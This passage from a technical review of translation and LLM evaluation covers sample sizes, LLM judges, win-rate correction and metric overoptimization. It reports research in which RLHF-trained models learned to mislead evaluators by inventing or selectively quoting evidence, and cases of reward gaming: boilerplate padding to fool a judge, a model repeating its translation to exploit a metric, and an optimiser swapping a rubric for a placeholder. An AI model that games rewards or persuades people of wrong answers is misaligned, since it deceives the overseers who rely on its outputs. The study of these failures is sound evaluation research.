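independent comparisons. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The table gives the number for other win rates, and the chance that a study of only 100 comparisons would find the difference.

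| True win rate | Comparisons needed | Chance of detection with 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 | 7% |
| 55% | 780 | 17% |
| 60% | 190 | 52% |
| 70% | 47 | 99% |

A study of 100 comparisons would miss a true win rate of 55% about five times out of six. Careless raters make this worse. If careful readers would choose the model 60% of the time but half of the raters choose at random, the observed rate drops to 55%, and the study needs four times as many comparisons to detect the preference.

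Suppose the study of 100 finds 52 wins. The 95% interval is

52% ± 1.96 × √(0.52 × 0.48 / 100) = 52% ± 9.8%,

or about 42% to 62%. The result is compatible with no preference, but also with a clear advantage for either system. Reporting it as "people saw no difference" would be a mistake.

To show that two systems are equivalent, researchers first decide which differences are too small to matter, such as any win rate between 45% and 55%. They can claim equivalence if the 90% confidence interval for the win rate lies entirely inside that range. (The interval is 90% because the standard procedure tests each end of the range separately at the 5% level.) With 50 wins out of 100, the interval runs from 42% to 58%, which is too wide to show equivalence. With 1,020 wins out of 2,000, it runs from 49% to 53%, so the researchers can conclude that any preference is small. If readers truly have no preference,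 a study needs about 860 comparisons for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within five points.

The best-known claim that machine translation had reached human quality came in 2018, when Microsoft's researchers announced that their Chinese–English system had reached human parity. Slator, a translation industry news site, quotes their definition, under which parity exists "if there is no statistically significant difference between human quality scores" for the machine's translations and for people's. By that definition, a smaller study is more likely to find parity because it is less likely to detect a difference.

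Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020), in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*, re-examined the claim of parity with better raters and more context. They found that the professional translations contained significantly fewer errors than the machine translations. They blamed the design of the original evaluation, which used bilingual crowd workers and didn't show them the surrounding sentences they needed to spot some errors.

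These calculations also require independent votes. In the study of stories by reasoning models, GPT-5 at automatic effort got 60% of 140 votes, but the votes came from seven raters who read the same 20 pairs. If the votes had been independent, the interval would run from 52% to 68%. The published interval, which allows for repeated raters and stories, runs from 43% to 78%, about as wide as 32 independent votes would give. Having more raters read the same few texts would not have fixed this problem.

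Ranking many similar systems takes even more data. Freitag and colleagues estimated that a ranking would need 951 professional ratings per system in English–German, and 3,720 in Chinese–English, to correlate at 0.9 with the ranking from their full data. WMT25 collected 326 to 450 ratings per system in most language pairs, though each rating covered a longer passage.

A small sample can explain why a study finds no human preference, but it is a much weaker explanation when raters significantly prefer the system with the lower metric score, as they repeatedly did at WMT25.

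### Raters who are persuaded by wrong answers

Human ratings can also rise when quality does not. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which usually means training against a reward model. They chose tasks with known correct answers so they could measure human approval and correctness separately.

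In the first task, a model answered a question on a passage of about 5,000 tokens by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which option was right. The researchers tried a general reward model, trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, and a task-specific one, trained on people's judgments of such arguments.

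In the second task, a model wrote a program and ten students had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. A pilot study had found that evaluators typically wrote two or three simple tests, so to imitate this, the researchers rewarded the model when its program passed the two easiest tests available. A program counted as correct only if it passed the full set, which averaged 34 tests. In both tasks, evaluators earned more for correct decisions.

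The last column below covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Human approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | +18.3 points |

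Correctness barely changed in any of the three experiments. When models had been trained with the task-specific reward model, evaluators did worse than if they had guessed. The trained models invented or selectively quoted evidence for wrong answers. Their programs were harder to read, and wrong ones often still passed the kind of tests the evaluators wrote.

In the programming task, the automatic measure was right and the raters were wrong, because running 34 tests is a better check than ten minutes of inspection. This weakens the usual advice to confirm a metric gain with human raters. New raters are a poor check on a proxy score that has the same weakness they do, and a reward model trained on hurried judgments may well have it.

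Later work casts doubt on how often ordinary training causes this. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) examines the original paper's code and argues that much of the effect may come from major bugs. In the reading task, the training code cut the passages so short that in almost nine cases out of ten the model lacked the information to answer. The reward model wasn't given the passage, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right.

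Chandna and colleagues reran the experiment with the general reward model. They supplied the full passages, which required a newer language model that could handle longer texts, and had that model reason before answering. Correctness rose from about 49% to 72% during training. When they shortened the passages again and kept the other changes, the model learned little, but correctness did not fall as the reward rose.

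The original researchers replied that they left the information out deliberately, because real evaluators don't have time to check long documents either, and that training software commonly shortens texts. Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three experiments and did not repeat the human evaluation, so their work doesn't refute the finding that evaluators approved more wrong answers from these particular models. It does suggest that a model is much less likely to learn to persuade instead of being correct when it has the information it needs to answer correctly.

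### Contrastive ESA

Better rating procedures could reduce some of these problems. Contrastive ESA saves time and reduces noise by showing several translations at once, but part of the reduction in noise comes from a clearer scale. In a small trial that showed one translation at a time, Zouhar and colleagues replaced ESA's continuous scale with steps of five points and described what each range means. For example, a score of 65 to 80 means a translation needs light proofreading. The average gap between two annotators' scores fell from 15.9 to 13.4 points, although each segment took about 11% longer.

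Showing annotators three translations at once helps less than the time savings suggest. A ranking based on only part of the ratings would correlate with the full ranking at 0.813 on average, compared with 0.802 when annotators see one translation at a time. Annotators also marked fewer errors per segment, 1.5 instead of 1.9, so some of the saved time may come from less careful reading. When they scored the same translation twice, the gap between their two scores was no smaller than with one translation at a time.

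Zouhar and colleagues also checked whether rating translations side by side biased the scores. A translation's position on the screen and its similarity to the others made very little difference. Translations scored slightly but consistently lower when shown next to a much better one, though grouping them at random should mostly even this out.

The number of translations annotators see at once may affect how human work compares with machine output. The professional translation ranked fifth of ten when annotators saw one translation at a time and third when they saw three or four, though the scores near the top were close. The study covered only English into Japanese and did not include Shy-hunyuan-MT. It also can't correct for a preference that all the annotators share.

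### The RATE protocol

Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026), in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, gave highly qualified people more time. Thirteen professional linguists re-annotated 497 segments from WMT24, each translated from English into Russian by seven machine systems and one person. Under their protocol, RATE, annotators classify each error, grade its severity from 1 to 5, and score accuracy and fluency separately from 0 to 100. A second group of bilingual annotators, who didn't need a translation background, rated the same texts with ordinary ESA.

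| | Original WMT24 ratings | New ESA ratings | RATE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time per segment | 34 seconds | 2.5 minutes | 6.3 minutes |
| Errors found per segment | 0.65 | 3.34 | 4.66 |
| Statistically distinct groups among the eight translators | 2 | 6 | 7 |

Most of the improvement appears in the second column, where the protocol was nearly the same as WMT's. The choice of annotators and the time they spent may therefore matter more than the new categories. Popov and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish the effect of RATE from that of its annotators, because no group used both protocols. Separating more systems also doesn't prove that the order is right, since annotators with strong but unusual tastes could separate them too.

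The human translation came third for accuracy, with 80.8 points against 83.7 for the best system, Dubformer, but first for fluency, with 87.1 against Dubformer's 84.1. When the two scores were averaged, the human translation came first by less than a tenth of a point. Which translation is better depends on how much a reader values natural prose, and a rating scale that mainly measures accuracy will favour the machine.

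Popov and colleagues also checked how many of the errors marked by the linguists were also found by other raters and two automatic methods. WMT's annotators marked 21% of them, the metric xCOMET-XXL marked 33%, and GEMBA-MQM, an LLM judge based on GPT-4o, marked 44%. The new ESA group marked 52%. The automatic methods found more of these errors than WMT's hurried annotators did, but fewer than the ESA group, whose bilingual annotators took longer. The measure doesn't penalise false alarms, so a method that marked every word would score 100%.

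RATE is too slow for most competitions. At the median speed, the 3,976 annotations come to more than 400 hours of expert work for one language pair, and Popov and colleagues paid the linguists twice the hourly rate of the ESA group. They tested the protocol only on English into Russian, and several of them work at Yandex, whose translation system was among those rated. RATE may be most useful on a small sample where a metric and ordinary raters disagree, to find out which missed the errors.

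## How can human labels correct a judge's win rate?

An LLM judge can compare thousands of pairs of outputs, while people can usually compare only a few hundred. If people and the judge compare some of the same pairs, a developer can measure how often the judge errs in each direction and adjust its win rate. This adjustment works even when nobody knows why the judge errs, whereas length control removes the effect of one known bias.

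### A judge with known error rates

Suppose a judge compares a metric-trained model with an expert pipeline. The correction needs two rates, both defined by what people choose:

- **Sensitivity:** among pairs where people prefer the trained model, how often the judge also picks it.
- **Specificity:** among pairs where people prefer the pipeline, how often the judge also picks the pipeline.

Let w be the true win rate, the share of all pairs in which people prefer the trained model. The judge's picks for the trained model include the pairs where it rightly agrees with people and those where people preferred the pipeline, so

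judge win rate = w × sensitivity + (1 − w) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for w gives

w = (judge win rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Epidemiologists have used this formula since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges.

Suppose the judge prefers the trained model in 72% of pairs. It agrees with people on 85% of the pairs where they prefer that model, but on only 45% of those where they prefer the pipeline. The true win rate is then (0.72 + 0.45 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.45 − 1) = 0.17 / 0.30, or about 57%. The table applies these rates to 1,000 pairs.

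| | People prefer the trained model | People prefer the pipeline | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge picks the trained model | 482 | 238 | 720 |
| Judge picks the pipeline | 85 | 195 | 280 |
| Total | 567 | 433 | 1,000 |

With these error rates, the judge's win rate would be 70% even if people were evenly split, so 72% is only slightly better than a tie.

The corrected rate estimates the win rate the human raters would have produced if they had judged all the pairs. If those raters prefer literal translations or miss factual errors, the correction will reproduce their mistakes.

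### Labels from the wrong outputs

Now suppose the developer measured specificity on outputs the model produced before it was trained against the judge, and found 75% instead of 45%. The formula then gives (0.72 + 0.75 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.75 − 1) = 0.47 / 0.60, or about 78%. The correction has moved the estimate from 72% to 78%, further from the true figure of 57%. Calibration, which means measuring the judge's error rates, therefore has to use outputs of the optimised model.

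Lee and colleagues show that the formula still works if the true win rate differs between the labelled pairs and the new ones, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. For ordinary models, a developer can therefore label one set of pairs and reuse it. But training a model against a judge is likely to change the judge's error rates. Training rewards outputs that the judge overrates, so the judge will more often pick the trained model when people prefer the pipeline, which lowers the judge's specificity.

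*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a case from contract-review software. An automatic optimiser rewrote an agent's prompt to raise its score from an LLM judge, which checked whether the agent's reasons matched a human reviewer's. The optimiser made the agent open every explanation with a standard passage full of terms the judge scored highly. The judge's pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no better at finding defects. The judge's error rates from before this change would have been useless for correcting the 80%.

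A judge's error rates can also differ between models that nobody has tuned to it. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had LLM judges mark two models' answers to exam questions with known solutions. Sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. On biology questions, Mistral Large scored 0.38 on this measure when judging Qwen 2.5 7B, but only 0.09 when judging Gemma 3 12B.

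*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) suggests estimating error rates separately for different kinds of output as a partial remedy. This could help if training changes how often each kind occurs, but not if it produces a kind that nobody has labelled.

### What the correction costs

The denominator in the formula is 0.30 in the example, so any error in the numerator becomes more than three times as large. Let p be the judge's win rate over N pairs, and let q₁ and q₀ be its sensitivity and specificity. If the human labels include m₁ pairs where people prefer the trained model and m₀ where they prefer the pipeline, the variance of the corrected rate is about

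[p(1 − p)/N + w² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ + (1 − w)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀] / (q₁ + q₀ − 1)².

With 2,000 verdicts from the judge and 200 human labels on a random sample of pairs, the 95% interval around 57% runs from about 36% to 77%. If the developer ignored the judge and counted only the 200 human choices, the interval would run from about 50% to 64%. Even with unlimited verdicts from the judge, this correction would need roughly eight times as many human labels to be as precise as the direct count.

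Lee and colleagues calculate when a corrected judge beats human labels alone. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85%, even in the most favourable case, where the true win rate is 50%. They tested seven judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, and none was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker judges. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval's easier comparisons.

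The correction removed most of the bias. Lee and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to estimate the Arena win rates of six older models, with a tenth of the human-labelled pairs for calibration. The corrected win rates were closer to the human ones for all six models, and the 95% intervals contained the true rate 95% to 99% of the time. But those intervals were 18 to 27 points wide on average, too wide to tell most competing systems apart.

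### Prediction-powered inference

Statisticians introduced a more efficient method, prediction-powered inference, in 2023. It starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to check whether the labelled pairs were unusual. Let h be the trained model's human win rate on n labelled pairs, j the judge's win rate on the same pairs, and J the judge's win rate on N other pairs. The estimate is

h + λ(J − j),

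where the weight λ determines how much the judge counts. With λ = 0, only the human labels matter. With λ = 1, the estimate equals J + (h − j), the judge's win rate on new pairs plus its measured error.

For example, people prefer the trained model in 58% of 200 labelled pairs, and the judge picks it in 75% of them. On 2,000 other pairs, the judge picks it 72% of the time. The labelled pairs seem to have been slightly favourable to the trained model, so the estimate should be a little below 58%. At λ = 1 it would be 55%, but this judge is too unreliable to count that much. The best weight is

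λ = Cov(human, judge) / [(1 + n/N) × Var(judge)],

where each choice counts as 1 for the trained model and 0 for the pipeline. At the earlier error rates, λ is about 0.33, which gives an estimate of 57%.

The 95% interval is

estimate ± 1.96 × √[λ² Var(judge)/N + Var(human − λ × judge)/n].

In the example, the interval extends about 6.5 points on either side of the estimate, compared with 6.9 for the human labels alone. The judge's 2,000 extra verdicts narrow the interval about as much as 20 more human labels would.

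This method requires no assumptions about the judge's error rates. If the labelled pairs are a random sample of the comparisons the developer cares about, the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the model was trained against that judge. A bad judge just makes λ small. The drawback is that each new model needs its own human labels, but an optimised model needs them anyway.

The table, calculated from the two variance formulas, shows how many human labels each method needs to match the precision of 200 human labels alone. It assumes a true win rate of 50% and unlimited judge verdicts.

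| Sensitivity and specificity | Error-rate correction | Prediction-powered inference |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1,050 | 168 |
| 80% | 356 | 128 |
| 85% | 208 | 102 |
| 90% | 113 | 72 |
| 95% | 47 | 38 |

Fiedler compared both approaches on the exam questions, where the answer key gives the models' true accuracy. The table shows Gemma's estimated lead over Qwen in percentage points, with 95% intervals, when Mistral Large is the judge. The last two rows used the same number of labels.

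| Method | Mathematics (true lead +0.3) | Biology (true lead +4.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected judge | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Error-rate correction, shared rates | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Error-rate correction, separate rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| Prediction-powered, separate labels | −0.7 (−5.0 to +3.4) | +14.2 (+9.0 to +19.5) |

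In biology, using the same error rates for both models made the judge's mistake much worse and produced a confident answer in the wrong direction. Prediction-powered inference got the direction right but overstated the lead by more than nine points, and its interval did not contain the true value. With a judge this poor, the estimate depends almost entirely on the labelled questions, so an unrepresentative set of them may explain the miss.

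In mathematics, the judge's measured error rates for the two models were similar enough that using the same rates for both seemed reasonable. But the correction based on shared rates still gave Qwen a significant lead when the models were practically tied. Fiedler recommends measuring the error rates for each model and making weaker claims when the judge is poor or the rates differ.

### How many labels a judge can save

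If judge verdicts are unlimited, prediction-powered inference cuts the number of human labels needed by a fraction equal to ρ², the squared correlation between the judge's choices and people's. In the example with 85% sensitivity and 45% specificity, ρ² is 0.11, so detecting a true win rate of 55% would still take about 700 human comparisons, compared with about 780 without a judge.

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that no unbiased method can do better than this correlation allows. It also shows that when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, ρ² is at most one half, so the judge can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most half, no matter how many verdicts it gives. This result is easiest to interpret for questions with right answers, because the judge and the model can both take the same test.

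Their experiments on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and MT-Bench usually showed smaller savings. Using a judge saved more than half the labels only when a leading model judged a much weaker one. This limit is most likely to apply when developers evaluate their newest model, which is where they most want help.

Dorner and colleagues also explain why a high agreement rate isn't enough to rank models reliably. If a judge agrees with people 85% of the time, its errors could all favour the same side, which would shift a model's score by 15 points. The errors could also raise one model's score and lower another's, so without more information, two models' order is certain only if their scores differ by more than 30 points.

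A better model can even get a lower score. If a model correctly answers every yes-or-no question the judge gets right, its remaining mistakes are all ones the judge also makes. Each time it fixes one, it disagrees with the judge and loses a point. In a less extreme test, Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B's answers as the answer key for ten leading models. Llama was right on 79% of the questions, but the models' ranking changed substantially.

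#### Which translation metrics help most

Prediction-powered inference also works with scores. To compare two translation systems, a developer averages the differences between their human scores on the labelled texts, then adjusts that average using the differences in metric scores. This again reduces the number of human labels needed by a fraction roughly equal to the squared correlation between the human and metric differences.

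*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) averages this squared correlation over all pairs of systems to rank metrics. A metric with a value of 0.4 would reduce the human annotation needed for the same precision by about 40%. Because the correlation is squared, even a metric that consistently ranks outputs backwards can save labels, with a negative λ.

The method was tested on six WMT datasets from 2022 to 2024 by repeatedly hiding most of the human scores and trying to recover the difference between two systems. The tests used 20 to 200 labelled texts and 800 unlabelled ones. GEMBA, an LLM judge, gave very narrow 95% intervals alone, but these contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. Adding human labels raised this to close to 95%, and the intervals were still narrower than with human labels alone. MetricX narrowed the intervals much more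 than BLEU did.

The ranking of metrics by savings differed substantially from the usual rankings by system-level agreement and was closer to those by text-level agreement. A metric that orders systems well on a leaderboard may therefore save little human work when a developer compares two of them. Tuning a system to a metric can also weaken the metric's correlation with human labels, so its average saving may overstate its value for that system. The estimate would remain unbiased, but the developer would need more labels than expected.

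The study also supports having raters score both systems' translations of the same texts. Using different texts for each system increased the variance of human-only comparisons by 16% to 181% on average, depending on the dataset. With few labels, the standard significance test for prediction-powered estimates can produce too many false positives, so Gao, Sicilia and Shi offer a permutation test as a safer alternative.

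### Can a judge replace a human annotator?

Some researchers want to stop collecting human labels once a judge has proved itself. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a formal test for this decision. It needs at least three human annotators and 50 to 100 items that they have all labelled:

1. Leave out one annotator. For each item, measure how closely that person's label matches the remaining annotators' labels, and do the same for the LLM's label.
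2. Calculate the share of items on which the LLM does at least as well as the left-out annotator, and the share on which the annotator does at least as well as the LLM.
3. Subtract an allowance ε from the annotator's share, because human labels cost more. The LLM wins if its share is significantly higher than what remains.
4. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The LLM passes if it wins against at least half of them.

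Calderon and colleagues tried six LLMs with four prompting methods on ten datasets, and at least one combination passed on nine of them. *AltRA-Test* (2026) extends the idea to projects where different people label different items. It replaces one label per item with the LLM's and checks that agreement within the panel doesn't fall by more than a set margin. LLMs passed in about half of its tests on real data, and the result depended mainly on the task.

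Passing the test doesn't show that the LLM is as good as an annotator, because of the allowance, ε. With ε = 0.1, an LLM that matches or beats the annotator on 60% of items can win even if the annotator matches or beats it on 65%, given enough items. Passing also doesn't show that the LLM is as good as a panel, because the test compares it with one person at a time.

More importantly for win rates, the test counts errors but not their direction. Suppose people are evenly split between a trained model and another system. An annotator who makes mistakes on 20% of pairs, equally often in each direction, gives the trained model a win rate of 50% on average. An LLM that makes mistakes on only 15% of pairs, but always in favour of the trained model, gives it 65%. The LLM could easily pass as the better annotator even though its win rate is 15 points too high.

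The test result also applies only to outputs like those in the sample. A judge that passed on ordinary outputs would have to be tested again on outputs from a model trained against it.

Some items don't have a single right label. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers usually combine several human ratings into one gold label, even though people may reasonably interpret the rating criteria in different ways. A judge can then lose credit for a reasonable choice that most raters didn't make.

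### Fitting a judge to a few labels

Developers can also use human labels to build a better metric. *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this with about 80 pieces of feedback, such as ratings or thumbs up and down. Its software has a language model write 17 judge-based metrics for the task and adds them to a library of 48 existing metrics. It then picks the most relevant metrics and fits a regression that weights their scores to predict the human feedback.

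They compared the results with a plain LLM judge that received the human annotators' instructions. The table gives Kendall correlations with human feedback, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement on the order.

| Task | GPT-4o-mini: judge → AutoMetrics | Qwen3-32B: judge → AutoMetrics |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified sentences | 0.272 → 0.321 | 0.294 → 0.316 |
| Chat answers | 0.259 → 0.324 | 0.334 → 0.342 |
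| Product descriptions | 0.161 → 0.334 | 0.272 → 0.382 |
| Code edits | 0.069 → 0.160 | 0.025 → 0.145 |
| Travel plans | 0.199 → −0.034 | 0.276 → 0.365 |

The fitted metrics did better in nine of the ten comparisons, although several gains were small. The exception was travel plans with GPT-4o-mini, where the dataset had only 72 examples and results varied widely between runs. Even at the highest correlation, 0.382, the metric orders only about 69% of pairs correctly, ignoring ties. Eighty labels can therefore make a metric more useful, but its win rates would still need correcting with other human labels.

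Agreement on the tuning examples can be misleading. In Wahi's report, an LLM judge rated the quality of code in software directories from 1 to 5. After tuning on 15 directories, it gave exactly the same score as human experts on 80% of them. With the same prompt, the judge matched the reference scores on only 51.9% of the full set of 54.

Overfitting probably doesn't fully explain the drop from 80% to 51.9%. The 80% figure is 12 matches in 15 cases, with a 95% interval of about 55% to 93%. Also, engineers had scored only 15 of the 54 directories, and a language model calibrated to their scores had labelled the other 39. The drop therefore doesn't directly measure how well the judge would agree with people on new code.

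Four rounds of rubric revisions added clearer definitions, score limits and instructions to check the reasoning, but agreement on the 54 directories never rose above its initial 46.3% and fell as low as 42.6%. Agreement then rose from 42.6% to 51.9%, a gain of five directories, when the judge had to write its reasons before its score.

In an early prototype, the automatic optimiser reduced the judge's measured error without improving its scoring. It replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder, and the judge's replies no longer contained any scores. The software then filled in a 3 for everything, which happened to be closer to the human average than the judge's real scores had been. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points, so the system selected the placeholder as the best rubric until a person noticed.

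## Can training be changed so that human ratings rise too?

Correcting a win rate gives developers a better estimate but doesn't change the outputs. To improve the outputs, developers have to change what they select or train for. Researchers have proposed many ways to do this, but have mostly tested them with other metrics or LLM judges. The best evidence from human raters supports the simple method of selecting outputs by their average score on several different metrics.

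### Is a held-out metric enough?

Developers often assume that a held-out metric will show whether quality really improved. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, tested this assumption with human raters. They had Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro write 128 candidate translations of each text and used each of 17 metrics to select one, although three of the metrics covered only African or Indian languages. For the twelve metrics that need a reference, they used minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding. For the other five, they picked the candidate with the highest score. The baseline was greedy decoding, in which the model writes a single translation by always choosing the most probable next token.

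The table shows some of the automatic scores, averaged over 14 language pairs. Lower is better for MetricX.

| Selected by | MetricX | XCOMET-XXL | CometKiwi-XXL | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (greedy) | 1.58 | 82.3 | 76.8 | 57.2 |
| MetricX | 0.66 | 85.5 | 79.0 | 50.3 |
| MetricX-QE (no reference) | 0.90 | 84.4 | 78.3 | 49.3 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 1.25 | 89.9 | 80.8 | 50.4 |
| chrF | 1.54 | 82.6 | 77.6 | 58.6 |

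The outputs selected with each metric scored best on that metric. Selecting by one learned metric also improved scores on the others, while overlap with the reference fell. A developer who selected outputs with MetricX and used XCOMET as the held-out metric would have reported a three-point gain.

Raters then marked errors under MQM in translations of 400 segments for each of six language pairs: Chinese into English, and English into German, Hausa, Hindi, Malayalam and Swahili. Selecting by a single metric generally did no better than greedy decoding. In four cases it did significantly worse, including MetricX for Chinese–English and MetricX-QE for English–Malayalam. Six other learned metrics scored MetricX-QE's selections above greedy decoding, but the raters scored those selections below greedy decoding. Reporting five or six held-out metrics would therefore not have revealed the problem.

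Earlier studies found that people preferred translations selected by a single metric. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that those gains came mostly from fluency, which newer models already have. Their results for Chinese user reviews fit this explanation. The table gives error points per segment, and its last column covers the ensemble described below.

| Type of error | Greedy | MetricX | Average rank |
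|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| Accuracy | 1.23 | 2.36 | 1.35 |
| Other | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Total | 2.28 | 2.93 | 2.06 |

MetricX selected translations with fewer than half the fluency errors but almost twice the accuracy errors. In one example, a seller says an order hasn't shipped yet but can go out in the afternoon. MetricX and XCOMET-XXL both selected a fluent translation in which the seller doesn't have the item in stock.

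Only one person rated each translation, and nobody rated randomly chosen candidates. Greedy translations are probably better than a typical random candidate, so the candidates a metric selected could have been better than average without being better than the greedy translations. But a developer gains nothing by generating 128 candidates if the selected one is no better than the greedy translation.

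### Why metrics make the same mistakes

Learned metrics are trained on much the same human ratings and use similar networks. If the raters tended to miss small changes in meaning, every metric trained on their ratings may miss them too.

A small extension of the earlier model shows the effect. A metric's score is now q + c + e, where q is quality, c is an error that all learned metrics share, and e is this metric's own error. All three are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1. Selecting the best of 128 candidates then raises the score by about 4.5, with 1.5 coming from each part. The score from a held-out metric with the same c but a different e rises by 3.0. This seems to confirm two thirds of the original gain, but only 1.5 of the 3.0 comes from higher quality.

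Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to Mint*, use the term "metric interference" for the problem that arises when developers use the same or related metrics for tuning and evaluation. For English-to-Chinese translation, they used COMET to select among 20 candidates from the translation model Tower. COMET rose from 87.2 to 88.4, and CometKiwi, XCOMET and MetricX also improved, but BLEU fell from 44.5 to 40.2. COMET and chrF still moved in the same direction for most individual translations, but they disagreed in about a third of cases, typically with COMET rising while chrF fell.

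Using a metric to filter training data seems to cause fewer problems. Pombal and colleagues trained a small model on the 80,000 examples that CometKiwi rated highest out of 10 million. It scored better than a model trained on a random sample on every metric they tried, with BLEU rising from 21.7 to 26.2. Each metric still tended to give higher scores to the model trained on its own selection, so the scores don't reliably show which filter was best.

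A mismatch like Shy-hunyuan-MT's had already appeared at WMT 2024, where a version of Tower that used COMET for MBR decoding ranked first on automatic metrics in all 11 language pairs but not with human raters. Pombal and colleagues checked which metrics would have ranked Tower more accurately. Switching to a held-out metric would not have helped, because MetricX scored 0.822 and XCOMET 0.820, against 0.828 for COMET, on a scale where 1 means full agreement with the raters about each comparison.

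Their correction, MintAdjust, learns to predict COMET scores from other metrics, using translations not selected with COMET. It then replaces Tower's inflated COMET scores with the predicted ones. This also scored 0.828 overall, though it did slightly better than COMET in comparisons with strong models such as GPT-4 (0.685 versus 0.678). Human ratings support the correction only weakly, and it changes the evaluation without improving any translation.

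### Selecting with several metrics

If metrics make different mistakes, averaging them should cancel some of the error. In the model above, selecting the best of 128 with a perfect metric would give an average quality gain of 2.59.

| Metrics averaged | Half the error shared | No error shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 1.64 | 1.83 |
| 10 | 1.79 | 2.36 |

Averaging metrics helps, but much less when they share errors. It therefore makes sense to combine metrics that work in different ways, even if some are weak alone.

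Kovacs and colleagues ranked the 128 candidates on each metric and selected the one with the best average rank. The version that raters liked most combined the learned metrics whose licences permit commercial use with overlap metrics such as chrF. It scored significantly better than greedy decoding overall and was the best system in five of the six language pairs. In the stock example, CometKiwi and COMET gave the wrong translation low scores, and the ensemble chose a different one. On Chinese news, however, greedy decoding did better, averaging 3.56 error points against 3.90 for both the ensemble and MetricX alone.

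Developers can apply the same idea to training by averaging several reward models. *RubricArmor* lists such ensembles among the common ways to limit overoptimization. However, the evidence from Kovacs and colleagues is about selection, and training can push a model much further towards errors that the metrics share. Shy-hunyuan-MT's reward combined a learned metric with an LLM judge, but the system still ranked higher on automatic metrics than with human raters.

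#### Comparing candidates directly

The University of Amsterdam's entry at WMT26 replaced translation metrics with pairwise comparisons. As *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* explains, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 each translate a passage eight times, with an instruction to improve on the previous version. Gemini 3.5 Flash then compares every pair of versions from the same model, in both orders. A version's score is its wins minus its losses, and each model's winner is then compared with the other model's versions.

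The researchers tested the judge on human scores from WMT25, with eight translations of each passage. The table shows each method's Kendall correlation with the human ranking and how often it picked the translation that people had scored highest. Random guessing would pick it 12.5% of the time.

| Method | Correlation, Chinese | Correlation, Russian | Best pick, Chinese | Best pick, Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
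| Gemini 3.5 Flash, pairwise | 0.22 | 0.31 | 20.2% | 36.0% |
| MetricX-24-XXL | 0.02 | 0.06 | 18.2% | 17.5% |

The judge was clearly better in Russian. In Chinese, its lead in picking the best translation was within sampling error for 198 passages, although its correlation was much higher. Some WMT25 teams had also tuned their systems to these metrics or related ones, which probably made the metrics look worse than they would on ordinary translations.

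In this test, the judge's verdicts matched people's more closely, but the translations came from other systems. The paper reports no human ratings of the entry's own final translations. Those come from a process that optimises for Gemini's verdicts, and Gemini also generated half the candidates. The WMT25 agreement figures may therefore overstate how well the judge works on the entry's translations.

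### Repairing a translation reward

When developers know how a metric fails, they can add a check for that failure to the reward. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Mending the Holes* for translation between about 100 languages. Many of these languages have few reference translations, so the researchers used MetricX without a reference.

MetricX had large gaps. It gave high scores to fluent translations in the wrong language, and even to paraphrases of the source in its original language. One very small model learned to write its translation twice, apparently because MetricX, which also accepts reference translations, treated the second copy as a reference that matched the first.

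Liu and colleagues added two checks. An output in the wrong language gets −25, the lowest possible MetricX score. Any other output gets

MetricX score + 20 × 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of the output's words that match a word in the source, and R is the share of the source's words that match a word in the output. Adding material lowers P, and leaving material out lowers R.

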